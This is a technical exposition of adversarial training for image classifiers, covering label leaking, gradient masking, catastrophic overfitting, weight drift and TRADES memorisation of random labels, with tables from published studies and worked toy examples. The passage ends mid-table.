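Rerunning the attack prevents this failure in a linear model, where FGSM is exact. In a deep network the problem can survive. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet. In every batch, they replaced half of the images with attacked versions computed against the current weights. They then tested the network on 50,000 validation images that it had not seen in training, with budgets on the 0-to-255 scale:

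| Attack in training and testing | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

With FGSM, the network was up to 12 percentage points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. At a budget of 8, it classified about 6,000 more images correctly after the attack than before.

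Most of the apparent gain must come from something other than robustness. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is always within the budget. Nor can it rise with the budget, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. The FGSM accuracy is higher than clean accuracy and rises with the budget.

Kurakin and colleagues call the effect *label leaking*. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the change it makes depends on that label. They believe the network learns to recognise this single-step change, because it is so simple and predictable, and to infer the label from it. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly after an attack that uses the true label, but misclassifies it after a corresponding attack that doesn't.

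A made-up network with one pixel shows how an attack can help its target. Let the pixel value z be 0 in every clean image, so that it carries no information about the label, and let half the images have label 1 and half label 0. The network computes

$$g(z) = z - 2z^3$$

and answers 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. On clean images g is 0, so the network always answers 0 and is right half the time. At z = 0 the slope of g is 1. FGSM with a budget of 1 therefore moves the pixel to −1 when the true label is 1, in order to lower the output, and to +1 when the true label is 0, in order to raise it. But g(−1) = 1 and g(1) = −1, so the network now gets every image right. The gradient is correct at 0 but misleading about a point a full step away.

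Suppose the attacker uses the network's prediction instead of the true label. The network predicts 0 for every image, so every pixel moves to +1. The network still predicts 0 for every image and is right half the time, and by the definition above the labels of all the images with label 1 have leaked. An attacker who knows the true labels but takes small steps makes the network get every image wrong, because each pixel stops near −0.41 or +0.41, where the slope of g reaches zero and the output is about −0.27 or +0.27.

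The ImageNet results follow the same pattern. Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained and tested with an attack that doesn't use the true label, such as a step towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. The change then depends only on the clean image and the weights, so it can't add information about the true label. The effect also disappeared with many-step attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied and harder to predict.

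A comparison from earlier in training supports the same conclusion. After 90,000 training steps, a network trained on FGSM scored 79.3% to 85.3% on FGSM images, depending on the budget. Kurakin and colleagues trained a second network on the same attack, but computed it from the predicted class instead of the true label. That network scored only 40.0% to 43.2% on FGSM images, hardly better than the 36.7% to 40.7% of a network without adversarial training. Much of the FGSM gain thus seems to have depended on the true label. This evidence is not conclusive, since an attack based on predicted classes may be a poor one to train on for other reasons.

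The network had learned a rule for reading the attack that worked very well on new images. It cannot have recalled stored copies, because these were validation images.

The earlier MNIST network also leaked labels, though nobody had noticed. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined it, they counted at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, at a budget of 0.3. The attack caused far more errors than that, so accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy. Accuracy also had little room to rise, because the network misclassified less than 1% of clean digits, compared with over 23% of clean images for the ImageNet network. Accuracy under attack that exceeds clean accuracy is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a network can leak labels even when its accuracy under attack is lower.

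### Removing the label is not enough

Kurakin and colleagues advise against using FGSM with true labels to measure robustness. For their final experiments, they trained on a single step towards the least likely class, which stopped the leak but did not make the network robust. At a budget of 8, the trained network scored 74.5% on images attacked with that single step, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network. When the attack took ten small steps towards the least likely class within the same budget, the trained network's accuracy fell to 3.0%, barely above the ordinary network's 1.8%. Against repeated small FGSM steps, it scored 23.5%, slightly below the ordinary network's 26.4%.

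So the network had learned to resist a single large step and very little else. Label leaking can't explain this, since neither the training attack nor the matching ten-step attack used the true label. A network can also pass by gradient masking, in which a single gradient becomes a poor guide to the harmful changes.

Networks can also fit the size of a perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues found that training with one fixed budget made the network robust only to that budget, so they drew a random budget of up to 16 for each image. Mądry and colleagues found a milder case in an MNIST network trained on PGD with a budget of 0.3. It stayed accurate under PGD at smaller budgets but lost accuracy sharply just above 0.3. Its first layer had learned to apply thresholds to the pixels, and they suspected that training had tuned these thresholds to the exact budget. The network did resist strong attacks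 within its budget, with 89.3% accuracy against 100-step PGD from 20 random starts. A fit to the budget is therefore less serious than a fit to the attack, but accuracy at one budget is still a poor guide to accuracy at another.

### Network size and the choice of attack

Kurakin and colleagues varied the width of their network from half to twice the normal size. With adversarial training, the widest networks were almost as accurate on one-step images as on clean ones, but no network came close to its clean accuracy under many-step attacks. They also tried training on many-step examples, but this took a lot of computation, lowered clean accuracy and did not make the network robust. They suggested that resisting many-step attacks might require much larger models.

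Mądry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on clean images, FGSM examples or PGD examples. For MNIST, they started with a tiny network of two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled its size, up to 16 times the original, and used a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network ("simple" in the table) with one whose layers were ten times as wide, using a budget of 8. The accuracies are for test images, and the loss is the average on the images each network trained on.

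| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Clean images | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| FGSM examples | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM examples | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD examples | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
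| PGD examples | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

The networks trained on FGSM had near-perfect accuracy against FGSM but zero accuracy against PGD. Their training loss did not reveal this failure. The wide network's loss was 0.00557, which means it typically gave the correct label of an attacked training image a probability of about 99.4%. Making the network wider brought it closer to a perfect fit to FGSM but did not improve its accuracy under PGD, which was lower than that of the networks trained on clean images.

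Both FGSM-trained networks also did better on FGSM images than on clean ones, by 3.5 and 4.8 points. Mądry and colleagues attribute the failure to label leaking, in which FGSM produces such a restricted set of examples that the network can overfit to them. Label leaking probably explains why the scores exceed clean accuracy, but it is less convincing as the whole explanation for the 0.0%, because the ImageNet network trained without true labels did almost as badly against a many-step attack.

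FGSM can be a reasonable attack to train on when the perturbation budget is small. Mądry and colleagues note that the loss is then often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD produce similar changes.

Training on PGD made the CIFAR-10 networks somewhat robust to PGD, but it required much more capacity. The smallest MNIST networks failed completely. They gave the same answer for every image, although the same architecture classified digits accurately when trained on clean images. Such a network is immune to every attack, because no change to the input affects its answer, but with ten classes it is right only about 10% of the time. Mądry and colleagues attribute the collapse to the more complicated boundary that robustness requires. The network has to separate whole boxes of allowed changes around the images instead of single points, and a network that can't represent such a boundary has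 to give up accuracy on clean images to get any robustness.

On CIFAR-10, widening the network cut the training loss on PGD examples from 1.11 to 0.0218, but raised accuracy on test images under PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%. The conference version of the paper, Madry (2018), adds that the wide CIFAR-10 network and the MNIST network both reached 100% accuracy under PGD on their training images. It presents this as good news about the optimisation, because the result shows that a network can fit the whole training set even against PGD.

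The wide networks trained on FGSM and PGD therefore both fitted their training attacks almost perfectly, but the FGSM network failed mainly when the attack changed, and the PGD network mainly when the images did. Under FGSM, the FGSM network lost at most 5 points of accuracy between training and test images, then the remaining 95 when the attack changed to PGD. The PGD network lost about 50 points between training and test images under PGD-7, and only another 4 when the attack grew to 20 steps.

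## How can training make the attack itself fail?

A network trained on FGSM can resist FGSM almost perfectly and fail completely against PGD, which label leaking doesn't fully explain. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced such failures to FGSM's reliance on the network's own gradients. Training changes the weights, which determine the gradients, so training can lower the loss by making FGSM a worse attack.

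### Two minima of one loss

One-step adversarial training minimises the average of L(θ, x_FGSM, y), where x_FGSM is the input after FGSM has changed it. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a flexible enough network can bring this loss close to zero in two very different ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{robust minimum:}\quad & L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0\\
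\text{degenerate minimum:}\quad & L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)
\end{aligned}$$

At the robust minimum, no change within the budget is harmful, whereas at the degenerate minimum harmful changes exist within the budget but FGSM doesn't find them.

A network with one input pixel shows the difference. Suppose the attacker may change the pixel by at most 1. Let m(δ) be the network's margin after a change of δ, which is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, and let the loss be log(1 + e^(−m)). Take two networks with these margins:

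$$m_A(\delta) = 6 - \delta \qquad\qquad m_B(\delta) = 5 - 24\delta + 24\delta^2$$

Both margins slope downwards at δ = 0, so FGSM moves the pixel to +1 in both cases. Both margins are then 5, so both networks have a training loss of about 0.007. No allowed change gives network A a higher loss. But network B misclassifies the input for every change between about 0.3 and 0.7, and its loss at 0.5 is 1.31. FGSM's single step goes past this region, while an attack that takes small steps stops inside it.

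Network B is a case of *gradient masking*. Its gradient no longer leads a one-step attack to the harmful changes, although they still exist. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system does well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

### Weaker attacks on ImageNet networks

Tramèr and colleagues tested for masking in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single steps towards the least likely class. On an ordinary Inception v3, the loss after one such step averaged 19% of the loss after a many-step attack. On the adversarially trained network, it averaged 7%. The one-step and many-step changes also pointed in less similar directions on the trained network, with an average cosine of 0.02, compared with 0.13 on the ordinary one. The trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17, compared with 0.10),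 so they had not vanished.

They then computed one-step examples on each network and tried them on others. The figures are error rates on 10,000 test images, with a budget of 16/256:

| Network under attack | Attack computed on the ordinary Inception v3 | Attack computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v4, ordinary | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 38.0% | 30.8% |
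| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 36.4% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 35.6% | 26.6% |

The examples from the adversarially trained network were easier even for networks with no defence. The ordinary Inception ResNet v2 misclassifies 19.6% of clean images, so the attack computed on the ordinary Inception v3 added about 18 points of error and the attack computed on the trained one about 11. (They were weaker examples, then, but not harmless ones.)

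"Overfitting to the examples" is therefore an incomplete description. If the network had only learned to recognise FGSM-like changes, those changes should still have harmed other networks about as much as before. Lower transfer alone could also mean that the trained network has different weaknesses from the others, but that can't explain the drop from 19% to 7%, which was measured on the trained network itself.

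A small change to the attack exposed much of the hidden weakness. Tramèr and colleagues moved every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, then took one gradient step with the other half. Against the adversarially trained network, this raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps of the same sizes reached only 58.3%, so a first step along the gradient at the clean image helped the attack less than a random one. On the ordinary network, the two gradient steps did better, with an error rate of 86.3% compared with 80.0% for the random start.

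Training on the randomised attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way scored over 90% against that attack but 18.0% against PGD-20.

*Ensemble adversarial training*, the remedy in the paper's title, adds examples computed on other, frozen networks to those computed on the current weights. The network being trained can't weaken the examples from the frozen networks, because they don't depend on its weights. With two such training sets, the loss after one step recovered to 13% and 18% of the many-step loss. The highest error rate on attacks computed on other networks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. But the new networks did no better than before against many-step attacks computed on the networks themselves. Resisting stored examples from frozen networks is much easier than resisting an attacker with full access to the network.

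### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also reach the robust minimum. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) started FGSM from a random point within the budget instead of from the clean image. With standard techniques for faster training, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD in about six minutes, compared with 17 minutes for PGD-7 training with the same techniques. They confirmed that the robustness was real on two small MNIST networks by computing worst-case accuracy exactly at a budget of 0.1. It was 96.8% for the network trained on FGSM and 96.7% for the one trained on PGD.

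Small changes to the recipe decided whether it worked on CIFAR-10. The budget here is 8/255, step sizes are on the 0-to-255 scale, and PGD takes 50 steps from each of ten random starts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
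| FGSM from a random start, step 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The early-stopping result shows that the network trained from the clean image was fairly robust for a while. Then, within a couple of epochs (passes through the data), its accuracy under PGD fell to zero, while FGSM still failed against it. Wong and colleagues named this *catastrophic overfitting*. They detected it by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images, and stopped training when accuracy on that batch suddenly dropped.

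The name can mislead, since overfitting usually means doing well on training data and badly on new data. Here PGD accuracy falls to zero on the training images too, and accuracy under FGSM rises on test images. What fails is generalisation from one attack to another. (Robust overfitting, the slow loss of robust test accuracy during training against a strong attack, is a separate problem.)

### The loss of local linearity

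Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse during training. They trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255, and measured it on test images. Within a single epoch, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD until then, as the average loss under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM.

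FGSM is exact where the loss is linear. To measure how nearly this holds within the budget, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined *gradient alignment*, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

Each entry of η is random between −ε and ε. An alignment of 1 means the gradient keeps its direction throughout, and a value near 0 means the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the gradient elsewhere. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

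This also helps explain why FGSM training works at first. An untrained ResNet-18 has an alignment of 0.85, so FGSM is a reasonable attack at the start, and training against it produces some real robustness. The network learns only later the weights that make the loss curve sharply near the images.

Such weights do not require a large network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse, at a budget of 10/255, in a network with a single convolutional layer of only four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, and its weights had grown far larger than those of the other three. When they set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. A network far smaller than those that fitted random labels can therefore reach the degenerate minimum, so the capacity to memorise can't be what makes the collapse possible.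 In the deep networks, though, they found no individual filters responsible for the collapse.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. In their experiments it prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32/255, but it made training about three times slower than plain FGSM because the penalty requires differentiating a gradient. GradAlign may also be less reliable than it was in those experiments. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, found that GradAlign training collapsed in all three runs at a budget of 16/255. The two studies used different training settings, which alone may explain the conflicting results.

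### Why random noise helps

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps by making the training examples more varied. FGSM from the clean image changes almost every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network might become robust only to changes of that size. When they ran PGD on collapsed networks, the successful changes tended to lie between the clean image and the edge of the budget, as they do for network B.

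Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD-10 examples after enlarging the change to every pixel to the full budget. This made the changes as restricted in size as those of FGSM, but the network still reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. This lack of variety is therefore not enough to cause the collapse when the attack takes several steps to choose the direction.

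They proposed instead that a random start helps because it makes the change smaller. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. If α is the FGSM step and the program then clips the change back to the budget, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2 - \tfrac{1}{6}\Big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\Big)^3}$$

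With ε = 8 and α = 10, a random start gives a root-mean-square perturbation of 7.1 per pixel instead of 8. With α = 16, the setting in which the random start failed, it is 8 again because every pixel changes by the full budget. With early stopping, FGSM with a step of 7 and no random start reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start and a step of 10. A random start raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

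A smaller average change may be one way to avoid the collapse, but it can't be the only one. N-FGSM, a later method from de Jorge and colleagues (2022), uses larger random noise and leaves out the clipping. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an extension of the random start, but without clipping, the noise makes the average change larger. Uniform noise of up to 8 followed by a step of 8 gives a root-mean-square change of about 9.2, against 8 for plain FGSM. In benchmark results at a budget of 8/255, N-FGSM still reached 47.77% under AutoAttack, with little variation between runs, while FGSM with a clipped random start averaged 43.09% and varied by more than five points.

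Adding noise to the training images may also make the network more linear. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that it raised local linearity, while three other common kinds of data augmentation did not. That would fit the four-filter network, in which the harmful filter was the one that amplified noise.

Teymourian and colleagues return to the fixed step size. They took a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of different sizes. A step of 2/255 cut its accuracy sharply, while a step of 6/255 left accuracy high. They call this *epsilon overfitting*. Network B behaves in much the same way, failing at 0.5 but not at 1. Their own method, SORA, varies the step from pixel to pixel and adapts its maximum size to the curvature of the loss. This need not conflict with the PGD-10 experiment, since a network can appear robust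 to one long step of fixed length more easily than to ten short ones.

They also propose using the cosine between the gradient that the attack uses and the gradient at the attacked image as an early warning. This adds almost no computation because training already computes both gradients. In one run, the cosine began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

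### Weight drift

These studies describe what happens to the loss around each image. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), a new single-author preprint, is about the weights instead. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of the weights in which each new batch counts for 0.05%.

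The collapse took place within the 100 batches between two saved sets of weights. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The rise in clean accuracy makes sense if the FGSM perturbations had become harmless, because the network was then in effect training on clean images.

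PGD-3, a short multi-step attack with steps of 2/255, did not reveal the problem. In closely spaced measurements, accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed. The collapse was more gradual than it looks in per-epoch measurements. The cosine between the attack directions declined over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy fell, and images classified with a small margin tended to lose their robustness first. In a second, independently trained network, images lost their robustness in a partly similar order.

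Pan's main claim is that the training loss hardly registers the change. He took twelve pairs of averaged and current weights from around the collapse and moved in a straight line from one to the other, recomputing the training attack along the way:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. For the six pairs taken after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69 to 77% of its starting value. Pan concludes that the weights drift off a plateau, and that training doesn't push them back because the loss is almost flat in that direction.

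That conclusion goes further than the measurements support. Pan's training uses heavy label smoothing, which replaces each label with a mixture of classes. With ten classes and the usual form of smoothing at this strength, a perfect fit still has a loss of about 1.44, while uniform guessing has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change is between an eighth and a fifth of that range. A flat path out of the robust region could also still lead to a lower loss, since the FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues eventually reached a training loss close to zero.

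The averaged weights kept 44 to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse. Pan saw this only after recomputing the network's normalisation statistics, without which the averaged weights perform no better than chance. The result is not very surprising, because after 100 batches about 95% of the average still comes from earlier weights. Better evidence comes from a published benchmark, in which the current weights collapsed in eleven CIFAR-10 runs. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of these runs and never collapsed in the other seven.

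Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. He combined this with a training method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The four runs with the reset averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.10% for the best earlier fast method in the benchmark. In one run, a threshold of eight points gave a final accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of ten triggered the reset one epoch later and gave 7.94%.

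Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. One run without the reset collapsed on test images while accuracy on the held-out images stayed high, so the trigger would have missed the collapse.

A more serious problem is that the reset doesn't rescue plain FGSM training, on which Pan made most of the measurements. Plain FGSM training ended at 38.34% with the reset, and at 0.00% with a version that pulled the weights continuously towards their average. Pan attributes this to the weights drifting persistently in one direction and taking the average with them. But a persistent drift suggests that something in training is pushing the weights, which fits poorly with the claim that they wander under random noise. Pan's account of what causes the collapse is therefore less secure than the measurements of it, which are valuable either way.

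### Do the explanations conflict?

On some training images, FGSM lowers the loss instead of raising it as intended. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these *abnormal adversarial examples* and reports that a few appear before the collapse, when the network is only slightly distorted. Teymourian and colleagues connect them to epsilon overfitting, in which the network is most confident at exactly the distance where the training attack lands. Network B would produce an abnormal example if its margin at 1 were a little higher than at 0.

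The 2025 work penalises these examples during training to prevent the collapse, but this doesn't always succeed. In the benchmark results that Pan reports, a version combined with N-FGSM reached 47.38% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but averaged only 8.74% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, with very large variation between runs.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a *backdoor*, an attack in which someone poisons the training data so that a hidden pattern, the trigger, makes the network give a chosen answer. They propose that FGSM changes come to contain a weak trigger for the correct class, much like label leaking, and that the network develops a separate pathway to detect it. As evidence, they note that collapsed networks classify FGSM versions of training images at least as well as clean ones. When they added a training term that discourages changes shared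 by a whole class, final accuracy under PGD-10 was 33.99% instead of 0.00%, with a budget of 16/255 and a random start.

That result suggests the mechanism is right but doesn't confirm it, because penalties with quite different rationales also prevent the collapse. Some of their other findings fit the trigger explanation less well. After the collapse, the main patterns in the FGSM changes overlapped completely between classes, though you would expect a trigger that identifies the class to differ between them. They reply that the trigger is only a small part of each change. FGSM changes for images of the same class were also less alike than PGD changes, even though PGD training is more stable.

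| Explanation | What it explains well | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal adversarial examples | Accuracy under FGSM above clean accuracy; slight distortion before the collapse | Doesn't explain why such examples suddenly multiply |
| Backdoor-like trigger | High accuracy on FGSM examples alongside failure under other attacks | FGSM changes within a class are not especially alike |
| Weight drift | Why training doesn't undo the collapse; why averaged weights survive longer | The reset fails on plain FGSM training |

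These explanations are largely compatible, because they describe the same event in the examples, the features and the weights. The weights could drift until the loss curves sharply near the images, which would produce abnormal examples, and the network could then learn to use whatever label information the FGSM changes carry. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) adds that collapsed networks lose almost all the features that several classes share, which is more a further description of the damage than a competing cause.

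The evidence conflicts on whether training rewards the collapse. A network that detects a trigger should have a lower loss on FGSM examples, and the jump in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% is consistent with this. But Pan finds no such improvement along the lines between averaged and current weights. Measuring the unsmoothed FGSM loss batch by batch through the collapse would help settle the question.

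The explanations also differ on where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues found unusually large weights in collapsed networks and suspect that these form the separate pathway. Penalising them kept training stable in all three runs at 16/255, with a final PGD-10 accuracy of 36.21%. Retraining a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch also restored stability, but they caution that the collapse tends to return. Pan found much more widespread damage. He took the parts of the network that had changed most and restored their earlier values, but this raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, still well below the 40.9% measured before the collapse. Both results could hold if the harmful weights are scattered thinly across many layers, since Pan restored whole blocks of weights and Zhao and colleagues penalised individual ones.

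## Can networks memorise adversarial examples with random labels?

The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD reached 100% accuracy on its attacked training images. Those images had their true labels, so the network could use features shared by images of the same class. Random labels are unrelated to those features, so a network that resists the attack on randomly labelled training images must have memorised each label for a whole neighbourhood of the image, or at least for the part of it that the attack searches. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks can do this by adversarially training them on images with random labels.

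### PGD training and TRADES

Their network was a WRN-28-10, a residual network 28 layers deep and ten times the usual width. They trained it on CIFAR-10 against PGD-10, with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, once with true labels and once with random ones. The random labels stayed fixed, but the program generated new adversarial examples against the current weights throughout training.

They compared two training methods. *PGD training* is the method of Mądry and colleagues, which minimises the loss on attacked images. *TRADES*, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, applies the label only to the clean image:

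$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i}\Big[L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(p_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p_θ(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one such list is from another:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The clean term, L, is small when the network gives the right label to the unchanged image. The KL term is small when no allowed change to the image alters the network's prediction much, even if that prediction is wrong. The weight β balances the two terms, and Dong and colleagues used β = 6.

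The split reflects the two ways a network can fail on an attacked image. The network may already misclassify the clean image, which the clean term addresses, or it may classify the clean image correctly but be fooled by a change within the budget, which the KL term addresses. A network that gives every image the same output has a KL term of zero, but the clean term penalises it. When Zhang, Xing and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

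Suppose there are two classes, and a network assigns the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 after the worst allowed change. The PGD training loss is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. TRADES adds the clean loss, −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, to β times the KL divergence, which is about 0.23, so with β = 6 its loss is about 1.46. If an untrained network assigns each class a probability of 0.5 on every image, the KL term is zero and TRADES reduces to ordinary training on clean images.

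### What the networks fitted

With true labels, both methods reached almost 100% accuracy under PGD-10 on the training images. With random labels, TRADES still did, but PGD training failed to converge. The table gives results for TRADES, with and without three common regularisers:

| Labels | Regularisation | Training, clean | Training, PGD-10 | Test, clean | Test, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
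| True | None | 99.73% | 99.65% | 77.53% | 37.47% |
| True | Crops and flips, weight decay | 99.50% | 97.28% | 84.26% | 49.16% |
| Random | None | 99.80% | 99.55% | 9.79% | 0.15% |
| Random | Weight decay | 99.84% | 99.53% | 10.13% | 0.23% |
| Random | Dropout | 99.15% | 92.23% | 9.04% | 0.17% |
| Random | Crops and flips | 99.36% | 86.10% | 9.71% | 0.24% |
| Random | Weight decay, dropout | 99.38% | 81.57% | 9.54% | 0.19% |
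| Random | Crops and flips, weight decay | 99.25% | 69.62% | 9.67% | 0.24% |

On clean test images, the random-label network did no better than guessing, and the attack then changed nearly all of the answers that happened to be right, leaving an accuracy of 0.15%. A network that ignored its input would have scored about 10% even under attack. Any robustness TRADES produced here was therefore almost entirely limited to the area around the training images.

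Dong and colleagues conclude that regularisers do not significantly affect the ability to memorise adversarial examples. That is fair for clean accuracy, which stayed above 99%, and for weight decay alone, but too strong for the other cases. Crops, flips and weight decay together lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by 30 points with random labels, but by only about two points with true labels. Longer training might recover some of the lost accuracy, since Inception took longer to fit random labels on clean images when the images were randomly cropped.

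The difference between the two methods also appeared on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, although TRADES did not reach 100% on SVHN. Results were similar with two other architectures, and when the Euclidean length of the change to each image was limited. TRADES could still fit random labels at a budget of 16/255, but at 32/255 neither method came near 100%, even with true labels.

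When Dong and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of random labels. Test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the noisy training set, as Arpit and colleagues had found in training without attacks. PGD training failed when 80% of the labels were noisy, but it can memorise arbitrary labels when there are fewer of them. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), standard adversarial training reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on a subset of images with shuffled labels.

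Fitting random labels in ordinary training doesn't make a network robust, even on the training images, whereas TRADES trains for robustness directly. *Multi-attacks* (2023) studied single perturbations that change the predictions for many images at once, and found that a network fitted to random labels without adversarial training was easier to attack in this way than one fitted to true labels. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested a regulariser that discourages a network from encoding random labels. On ImageNet, the regulariser raised accuracy under PGD, FGSM and another gradient attack, though at a budget of only 1/255.

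### Why PGD training fails to converge

Since TRADES fitted the random labels with the same architecture, PGD training probably did not fail for lack of capacity. Dong and colleagues also tried larger networks, other optimisers, other learning rates and the weaker FGSM attack, but none of these helped. PGD training did converge when they cut the perturbation budget to 1/255, but not at 2/255 or above.

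They blame unstable gradients. Write J for the worst-case loss, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed changes δ. Suppose that moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient of L with respect to the weights by at most K·r, for some constant K. Then, for any two settings of the weights θ₁ and θ₂,

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta J(\theta_2)\|_2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1, x, y) - \nabla_\theta L(\theta_2, x, y)\|_2 + 2\varepsilon K$$

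The proof takes one application of the triangle inequality. At θ₁, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient at some attacked input within ε of x, so it differs from the clean gradient by at most εK. The same holds at θ₂. Going from the worst-case gradient at θ₁ to the clean gradient at θ₁, then to the clean gradient at θ₂, and finally to the worst-case gradient at θ₂ adds εK at each end. ∎

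When θ₁ and θ₂ are close, the two clean gradients are nearly equal, but the extra term 2εK doesn't shrink. For example, suppose a model has one weight w and one input x = 0.2 with label +1, the budget is 0.1, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−wx)). For w close to zero, the gradient with respect to w is about −x/2.

| Weight | Worst-case input | Worst-case gradient | Clean gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
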